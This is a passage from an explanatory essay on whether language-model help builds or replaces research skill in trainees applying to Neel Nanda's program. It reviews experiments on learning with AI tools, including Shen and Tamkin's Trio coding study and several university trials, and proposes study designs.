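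An oral defense would not fully answer the objection, because an applicant could take every decision from a model, study the reasoning afterward and defend it well. This would show understanding, which is worth something in a trainee, but not the ability to come up with the decisions. Interviews also favor people who are confident and fluent in spoken English, so they would bring back some of the unfairness that writing help removes. A grader could reduce this by scoring only the content of the answers and using the interview to catch people who don't understand their own project, without ranking the rest by how well they speak.

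The paid sprint already gives Nanda a slower check, since participants have more time to show their own poor judgment. But the sprint also ends in a finished project, this time by two people, so he has to separate each partner's contribution from the other's and from the model's. He can't watch everyone closely because, as he points out, there is one of him and more than 30 of them. The sprint also comes too late for anyone who lost a place in the exploration phase to an applicant who relied on a model's judgment.

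## Whether AI help builds or replaces research skill

Nanda uses the task to select people, but he also wants it to be worthwhile for those he turns down, mostly through what they learn from it. Allowing language models could help with one aim and hurt the other. An applicant who has Claude write all the code might submit an excellent project and be no better at research afterward. Another might work everything out by hand, learn a lot and get rejected for having too little to show.

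Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do while they practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts and carries over to new problems. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) expresses learning as ΔK = K₁ − K₀, where K₀ and K₁ are what someone can do without AI before and after a period of using it. The quality of the work they produce with AI is a separate quantity, *Y*. Nanda sees *Y* when he reads a write-up, and *Y* can rise while ΔK is zero or negative. One reason is that people often learn more from practice that feels harder, because they have to recall things and find their own errors, and they may lose that learning if a tool does this work for them.

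Nanda's scholars will have models at work, so ΔK isn't quite what he needs either. He needs people who do better with a model than the model would do alone. To do that, they have to learn to notice when the model is wrong.

### How Nanda tells beginners to use models

In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then learn by doing research, and to use language models throughout. In his second interview with 80,000 Hours, he said anyone entering a field without using them is making a mistake. He thought it wrong to demand perfect reliability from the models, because the junior people whose work they can match aren't perfectly reliable either.

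Much of his advice is about keeping the learner active. He thinks asking a model to summarize a paper is too passive, because people can't easily tell from reading a summary whether they have understood the paper. He prefers to summarize it himself and ask for corrections, or to have the model set questions and mark the answers. Similarly, in his exercise for learning interpretability techniques, the learner gives the model a survey of the field, explains each technique in their own words, and revises until they get everything right. The learner presents the explanation as someone else's to avoid flattery from the model.

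His advice on code depends on why the person is writing it. If they are writing it mainly for the experience, they should write it themselves and use the model only as a tutor. He therefore recommends coding a simple transformer (the kind of network behind language models) from scratch. He also wants beginners to know the core techniques, such as linear probes, well enough to code them on a small model. If someone only needs a result and will never build on the code, an agent can write all of it.

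Applicants can follow both this advice and the rule. General study doesn't count toward the time limit, so they can write code by hand while preparing and delegate it to a language model during the timed work. But the timed work is the part most like real research, and it is also where the pressure to delegate is strongest.

A beginner also has to judge answers that draw on more knowledge than they have. Nanda suggests giving one model's answer to another, ideally from a different company, and asking it to find the flaws. He accepts that the second model may find too many and calls this the right problem to have. That is true for an expert, who can quickly dismiss the bad objections. A beginner may be no better at this than the agents Kirgis and colleagues studied, which failed to separate serious flaws from minor ones.

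Novices can check some things without expertise, by looking up a function in the documentation or running an experiment. The applicant with the invented truth probe didn't need to know more than the LLM to see the score fall to 61%. However, they couldn't learn from a quick experiment whether the question was worth asking.

### Experiments that found losses

The experiment closest to an applicant's situation is in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

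The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% difference. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Because the study was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3 SD, so the true gap could be small or very large. It was largest on debugging questions, probably because the group without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes on their queries.

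Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
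| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The last group had the model write their code and still scored highest, which suggests that what people do with the code matters more than whether they wrote it themselves. But that group had only two people, and everyone chose their own approach, so the people who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with.

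*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested the kind of agent that applicants are more likely to use. Fifty-four computer science students, most of them postgraduates, built a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their code directly, and the rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent group did better on the game but much worse (by more than 0.8 SD) on questions about their own code. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, despite starting from better code.

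Balepur and colleagues also gave the students a quiz on web programming beforehand. Students with higher quiz scores built better games if they had the chatbot, but not if they had the agent, because nearly everyone with the agent did well. In both groups, quiz scores predicted how well students understood their code, which strengthens the case for an oral defense of the application.

### Experiments that found gains

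Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen half could use AI tools, including GPT-4o. On a supervised test without AI, the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Its members had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching.

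The students who mostly asked for explanations kept their test gains. Those who mostly had the AI write for them produced better essays that day, but the improvement was gone a week later, when they wrote without the AI. Like the programmers, the students chose how to use the tool, and stronger students tended to gain more.

Different instructions may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could, while Contractor and Reyes told students to learn a topic and paid them partly for their results. The studies also differed in many other ways, including subject matter. But if the goal matters, an applicant may learn a lot from a model while preparing and much less from the same model during a 12-hour project that Nanda will grade.

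Other trials randomized the form of the help, so their results don't depend on who chose which approach. Fan summarizes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Ordinary access to GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered them by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 SD on most measures. Nanda's exercise is similar, since the learner explains and the model criticizes, but empathic communication is a very different skill from interpretability research.

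Learners can also get too little help. Fan reports that in a semester-long trial with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who got direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising as those who got questions that only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

### Two university trials

Giving a whole class access to AI has also had mixed results. In *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland an AI tutor for their courses, which had 2,379 students in total. Among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations.

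It is hard to attribute these numbers to students' use of the tutor. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that only about 15% of students with access used it. If the harm came only through use, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 0.37 / 0.15, or 2.5 SD, which is not believable. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) makes a similar objection and adds that only two instructors ended the term with the tool set to guide students instead of answering them. Access may have changed the classes in some other way, or the instructors may have differed to begin with. Liu and colleagues also found that 73.8% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work, so very few students did what Nanda recommends without being told to.

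In the other trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59) on assessments where students couldn't use AI, typically supervised exams on paper.

### From coding and coursework to research judgment

None of these experiments tested trainee researchers on research decisions. They mostly measured whether people could remember facts, explain code or solve set problems, and Nanda has no particular reason to care whether a scholar remembers, for example, how Trio works. Many also used GPT-4o or similar models, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

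Nanda should care more about debugging. An applicant who reads through the data because the code misbehaves may notice that the false statements are longer than the true ones, while one whose agent fixes every problem may never look at it. People can probably also lose practice at judgment, as they do at coding. Someone who always asks the model for rival explanations gets little practice at thinking of them. They could take a few minutes to write their own list first and compare it with the model's to see what they had missed.

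The closest evidence on trainees with mentors comes from Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on open-source software under volunteer mentors. According to Google's *Guidance for GSoC Contributors using AI tooling in GSoC 2026*, the mentors' most common concern is that people who generate solutions with AI won't develop skills in programming, problem-solving and "thinking properly". The guidance advises contributors to use AI more for research and learning than for core logic, and not to use any output they don't understand.

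It also suggests offloading tedious work, such as debugging. That may be bad advice for a beginner, since Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in debugging. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 of the program's mentors and administrators. One described debugging with a contributor as hard mental work that had helped them both grow. Another mentor had a contributor who couldn't submit more code until their AI usage limit reset. When that mentor asked contributors why they had made a change, the contributors replied with AI-generated answers.

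Xing and colleagues didn't interview any contributors, so this is evidence of what mentors believe. Mentors notice the people who struggle, but some mentors also thought AI helped, for example by letting contributors ask more nuanced questions.

### The argument from more practice

The best reply to the mentors is that trainees who run experiments faster get more practice at the slow skills. If those skills are slow to learn because feedback is scarce, more projects should help. Suppose a small project takes 20 hours, 15 of them coding, and a model cuts the coding to 3 hours. The project then takes 8 hours, so a trainee with 100 hours can finish 12.5 projects instead of 5.

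Whether trainees who use AI learn more depends on how many decisions they still make. If each project involves 10 important decisions, the trainee without AI makes 50. The one with AI must make 4 per project to match that, and gets two and a half times as much practice by making all 10. If they leave 8 to the model, they get less practice than the trainee without AI. Faster coding also doesn't speed up feedback that is slow for other reasons, such as other researchers' verdict on an idea.

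AI help might also let mentors use their time better. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts AI had replaced questions to senior colleagues about syntax, libraries and implementation. The developers still asked them about project conventions, business rules and design decisions. A similar shift in research would leave more of Nanda's weekly meeting for research taste. But most of the developers also thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and trial and error.

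Nanda saw his scholars improve as models got better, but this doesn't settle whether AI help builds research skill, because he was judging work they did with the models. Yao's study of competitive programmers, which Fan cites, is more relevant because these programmers solve many problems and get quick feedback. Signs that they relied on AI in practice predicted smaller gains in skill, but only for those who used it as a substitute for their own work. This fits the argument, though it is only a correlation.

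Randomly assigning trainees to different ways of working for several weeks would give better evidence. Banning AI in one group might not work, because 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI in Shen and Tamkin's first pilot used it anyway. Two groups could instead use a model for code, with trainees in one group required to write down their own hypotheses, objections and next steps before asking the model for any. A third group could work with much slower tools, to test whether speed helps.

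Afterward, all the trainees would judge unfamiliar experiments, some with a hidden flaw like the length difference, and choose what to run next. They would do this first without a model and then with one, and graders would compare their answers with the model's own. If the argument from more practice is right, the trainees with fast tools will complete more experiments and also judge the new ones better. If they complete more but don't judge better, they didn't learn much from the extra practice.

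Nanda's exploration phase is too small to test this reliably. If its 32 people were split into two groups, an effect would have to be about 1 standard deviation (SD) for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is larger than the loss Shen and Tamkin found. Detecting an effect of 0.4 SD with the same probability would take about 100 people per group, or six rounds of the exploration phase.
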